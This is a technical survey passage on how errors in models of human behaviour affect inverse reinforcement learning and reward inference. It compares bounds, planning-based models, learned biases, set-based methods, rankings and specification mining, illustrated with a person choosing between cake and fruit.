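No model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan give both a discouraging and an encouraging answer in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022).

The discouraging answer applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any recorded set of demonstrations, Hong and colleagues can construct an imaginary demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose true goals are far from the inferred ones. This demonstrator is extraordinarily likely to choose exactly the recorded steering angles, but no likelier than usual to choose angles that are almost identical. Hong and colleagues accept that real people are unlikely to behave like this.

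Their encouraging answer is an upper limit on the error. If θ* stands for the true numbers in the reward function and θ̃ for the inferred ones, then on average over possible sets of demonstrations

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average mismatch between the person's choices and the model's predictions, in the situations the person actually meets. The limit holds if exactly one reward function fits the data best and if the person's choices respond to their rewards in a regular way, which the constant c measures. Roughly, as cake becomes more valuable to Ruth, she may switch from fruit to cake but must never switch back. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the second condition.

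Researchers simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and had ten real people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the researchers moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards the way people really played, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. But the learner had to infer only one number in each experiment, such as the position of the landing pad. People's goals have many more dimensions, and an error in any of them could go unnoticed.

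Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. One of their results concerns the discount rate, which is the fraction of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later. At a rate of 0.99, a reward of 100 on the next step is worth 99 now. They proved that nearly correct results are not guaranteed, however close the assumed rate is to the true one, contrary to their 2022 presumption that a nearly correct rate would be enough.

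Suppose that entering a room earns 990 points and leaving it on the next step loses 1,000. For somebody with a discount rate of 0.99, the detour is worth 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. These points would never affect her behaviour, so a learner that assumes this rate can't tell whether her reward function includes them. If her rate is really 0.98, the detour is worth 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10. An assistant that combined the true rate with a learned reward function that included these points would send her into the room repeatedly if nothing else she cared about was worth as much as 10. If the two rates were closer, larger point values would have the same effect.

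The example does not contradict Hong and colleagues, who show that the mismatch D grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount rate. Their result requires that only one reward function fits best, and in the example the data fit equally well with or without the payments. Skalse and Abate object that this condition fails in most real cases. They agree that one could restrict the learner to reward functions without such payments, provided the true one is still among them.

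The two teams also disagree about what counts as a large error. Suppose that β is 1 and Ruth prefers fruit by only 0.001. She takes fruit on 50.025% of days, and would take it on 49.975% if she preferred cake by the same amount. A tiny change in her behaviour therefore reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate count this as the largest possible error, because their measure depends only on how a reward function ranks possible behaviours, not on the size of the differences. They use such results to prove that no continuous behaviour model, including the exponential one, is safe against small errors. Hong and colleagues would count the reversal as almost no error, because they measure the distance between the numbers themselves. Acting on the wrong preference would also leave Ruth almost no worse off, but Skalse and Abate show that distance between numbers is an unreliable measure in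 other cases.

Small errors in the model therefore stay small if the data and background knowledge single out one reward function, if choices respond regularly to rewards, and if we care about average losses rather than the worst case. The first condition is the easiest to work on. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, so that it can distinguish reward functions in one environment that look alike in another. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others. It assumes that the expert behaves optimally apart from random variation of a known size, and its guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the expert falls short of that. Varied environments therefore don't help with mistakes that the expert makes everywhere.

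### Modelling how people plan

Instead of tolerating a wrong model of the demonstrator, a learner can build a better one. A known bias can even be useful. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which one they prefer. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but the observer can infer the person's preference from this only if they know the person is overoptimistic.

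People often fail because they don't plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) builds this limit into its model of the demonstrator. The modelled agent searches for a plan until it has used up a limited budget of steps, carries out the most promising partial plan, and then searches again. The size of the budget and the order in which the agent explores its options both vary at random. The learner keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move, drops the unlikely ones, and extends the rest.

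*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) includes a test in a maze with three gems and locked doors, where each key works only once. The agent uses its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem. It should have collected two other keys first, and now it can never reach the gem. Human observers recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened, and so did a learner with the planning model. A learner with the exponential model became less confident that the agent wanted the red gem and more confident that it wanted the yellow one, the only gem it could still reach without a key. This learner treats every failure as evidence against the goal because it assumes that the agent can foresee all the consequences of a move.

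Alanqary and colleagues extended the model to cover slips of the hand and mistaken goals, as when somebody stacks lettered blocks to spell "paer" instead of "pear". In the maze, the extended model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 people. The exponential model did slightly better for pure slips of the hand.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often the learner ranked the true goal first. This table gives the results three quarters of the way through each episode, for a mixture of good and bad plans. The exponential model requires the learner to work out the best behaviour for every goal, so the researchers tested it both in a realistic form and with advance access to the routes the agents would take.

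| Domain | Possible goals | Planning model | Exponential model | Exponential model with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The realistic exponential learner did badly in the three larger domains mainly because it ran out of computing time. With advance access, it ranked the true goal first more often than the planning model did in all four domains. So the planning model's main benefit on ordinary mixtures of behaviour is speed, though it is more accurate in cases like the wasted key.

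The bad plans in this test came from the same planning model that the learner assumed. When five people acted instead, the learner still ranked the right goal first in 79% of maze cases and 73% of block cases. When simulated agents judged their progress with the blocks more crudely than the learner assumed, the share of cases in which it ranked the right goal first fell from 87% to 43%, partly because such agents behave erratically.

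The method relies on a theory of how people plan and a short list of possible goals, neither of which comes from the demonstrations. The list includes the true goal and leaves out wasting keys. The theory also has to cover the kind of mistake the demonstrator makes. This one covers failures to think ahead, but Ruth could plan her lunch perfectly well and still take the cake out of habit, so this learner too would conclude that she wants it.

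### Learning the mistakes from data

Psychologists have catalogued so many biases that having a neural network learn them is appealing. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated people in small grid worlds in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained one network to act as the planner while inferring the reward functions.

Without further assumptions, the learned planner and the learned rewards together reproduced the behaviour, but an agent that pursued the learned rewards on its own earned about zero on average, no better than with random rewards. This is what one would expect from the theorem about Ruth's planner. Shah and colleagues then tried two remedies, both of which assume that a person makes the same kinds of mistake in every task. In one, they told the learner the true rewards in half of the tasks, so that it could learn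 the biases there and apply them to the other half. In the other, they first trained the planner to behave optimally and then let it adjust to the human behaviour, hoping it would settle on a nearby explanation rather than an anti-rational one.

Learning the demonstrator's planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But a network that can learn a planner only approximates good planning, and the loss from this approximation was much larger than the gain. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

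Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (*Supervised Reward Inference*, 2025) avoid that loss by leaving out the planner. They train a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples for which they already know the reward. On the benchmark that Shah and colleagues used, with 5,000 training examples, the method recovered nearly all of the available reward for every type of simulated bias.

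They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm had to pick up an object and take it to a target, but in the demonstrations it only reached towards the target without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Robots that imitated the demonstrations got no closer than where they started. In another test, the demonstrator circled around a wrong position. The inferred rewards were still almost as good as the true ones for the simple task of reaching a target (93% against 96%).

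A consistent error does no harm here, because the network can learn to undo it. If an arm always reached for the mirror image of its target, or if Ruth were anti-rational, labelled examples would soon show this. Random errors are harder to undo because they destroy information. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method does as well as the demonstrations allow.

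The method depends on known rewards and needs a lot of them. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with the correct reward. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations in each, performance with the circling demonstrations fell from 93% to 50% on the reaching task, and from 78% to 2% on the harder one. If the labels left out situations that the robot later explored, it sometimes found high rewards there that weren't real.

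In a simulator, the experimenter sets the goal and so knows the reward. With people, the experimenter has to design tasks whose reward is known. Filan mentions that economists do this by paying participants in lottery tickets, because two tickets are exactly twice as good as one. Learning from these tasks also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in them as in new tasks. Someone playing for lottery tickets in a laboratory may make quite different mistakes from someone choosing lunch.

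### Keeping every reward function that fits

A learner could also consider only how bad the mistakes are, without modelling them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) starts with an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses through mistakes. The learner keeps every reward function under which the demonstrator loses no more than that. If several people demonstrate the same task, it keeps only the reward functions that meet every demonstrator's limit.

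Suppose that Ruth's reward is c for cake and 1 − c for fruit, and that the true value of c is 0.2. If she always took fruit, she would earn 0.8 per lunch. By taking cake on 80% of days she earns 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so she loses 0.48. The learner's conclusion depends on the limit that somebody gives it:

| What the learner knows | Values of c that it keeps |
|---|---|
| Ruth loses at most 0.1 | 0.44 to 0.75 |
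| Ruth loses at most 0.48 | 0.20 to 1 |
| The same, and a colleague with the same tastes who always takes fruit loses at most 0.1 | 0.20 to 0.55 |

A limit of 0.1 is too optimistic and excludes the truth. The correct limit rules out very little, so it allows the truth but also the possibility that Ruth cares only for cake. Evidence from the colleague narrows the range considerably, but only if the colleague and Ruth have the same tastes.

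Kim and colleagues prove that such a set can shrink until every reward function in it makes the truly best behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that behaviour. This requires the demonstrators to make sufficiently different mistakes and the limits to be almost exact, not merely safe. They also construct cases in which the exponential model and a ranking method still have substantial error, while their own method has almost none.

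What the learner can infer depends entirely on the limits, and it isn't obvious where they would come from. We could calculate that Ruth loses 0.48 only because we already knew what she wanted. Test scores or years of experience may provide rough limits for drivers or robot operators, but rough limits leave a wide set of possible reward functions. The set always includes one that values everything equally, since nobody can lose anything under it, so the learner needs another rule for choosing among them.

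*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the action whose worst possible loss over the set is smallest. If c could be anything from 0.20 to 1, an assistant that follows this rule should order cake on five days in eight, and would lose at most 0.375 per lunch on average. If c lies between 0.20 and 0.55, it should order fruit on six days in seven, and would lose at most 0.09. The user can judge from this maximum loss whether the evidence is good enough for the purpose, which isn't possible when a learner picks one reward function from the set and treats it as the truth.

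### Rankings and labelled failures

People who can't perform a task well may still recognise a good performance, so some methods ask people to rank demonstrations or mark the failed ones. One labelled failure can be as informative as the bank's single answer about a full withdrawal.

Rankings can help a learner outperform its demonstrators. If a mediocre driver ranks above a bad one, the learner can identify what the mediocre driver does better and go further in that direction. Kim and colleagues note that, in theory, these methods improve on the demonstrations but may not recover the true reward. They add that rankings don't help when two demonstrators are equally good at different things.

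The assumption about mistakes hasn't gone away either, because it now applies to the judge. According to the usual model, the probability that a judge prefers performance 1 to performance 2 is

exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two performances. This is the exponential model again. A judge who wrongly prefers the flashier driver 80% of the time will mislead the learner just as Ruth's habit did, and a panel won't correct this if its members share the same weakness, as programmers often do.

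Schwarzer and colleagues describe a variant that needs no judge. It adds random actions to a demonstration and assumes that more noise makes the result worse. That assumption is reasonable for a competent driver, but not for Ruth. If a coin toss replaced half of her choices, she would take cake on 65% of days instead of 80%, which is better by her own standards. The method would rank the noisier lunches lower and learn that she wants cake.

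### Rules instead of rewards

Some researchers infer rules from demonstrations, much as a specification miner does. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2017) argues that a reward function is often the wrong way to represent a task. Reward functions usually score each situation by itself, so they can't directly express a requirement about order, such as "close the file after opening it". A logical specification can, because it classifies a whole sequence of actions as acceptable or not. Engineers can also combine several specifications and check them with existing verification tools. However, a specification can't express degrees of success, so it can't represent "run as fast as possible", though "win the race" may produce the same running.

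To allow for imperfect demonstrations, these methods use *maximum entropy*, a relative of the exponential model that assumes demonstrators satisfy the specification at a certain rate and are otherwise as random as possible. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) uses it to calculate how probable each specification is, given the demonstrations.

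One mistake in ten hardly matters when the learner is inferring a single rule. Suppose that random sequences of file operations leave the file closed 10% of the time, and that nine out of ten demonstrators close it. Under the rule "close the file", each of the nine good demonstrations is 9 times as probable as under random behaviour, and the bad one is one-ninth as probable. Together, the ten demonstrations are 9⁸, or about 43 million, times as probable under the rule as under random behaviour.

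Comparing the demonstrations with random behaviour also gives some protection against common mistakes. If nine out of ten people forget to close the file, a miner that follows the majority learns that files should stay open. The comparison gives that rule no support, because random behaviour leaves the file open equally often. The learner therefore avoids the wrong rule, though it doesn't discover the right one. A shared mistake that takes some effort, such as saving every file twice, would still look like part of the task.

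*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that can identify a state machine from only one or two expert demonstrations. The method tentatively labels other sequences as successes or failures, choosing labels that make the expert's behaviour more probable, and then looks for a state machine that agrees with them. If the expert took a long route, for instance, the method might infer that the short route breaks a rule. The miners that Ammons and colleagues considered couldn't make such inferences because they had only the traces, whereas this method also has a model of the environment and assumes that an expert wouldn't take a detour without a reason. If the expert had overlooked the short route, the method could wrongly infer a rule against it.

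The system in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) can recover from such an error because it keeps several candidate rules after the demonstrations, then has the robot attempt the task and asks the teacher to judge the attempt. A teacher who has always taken the long route out of habit may accept the short one when the robot takes it.
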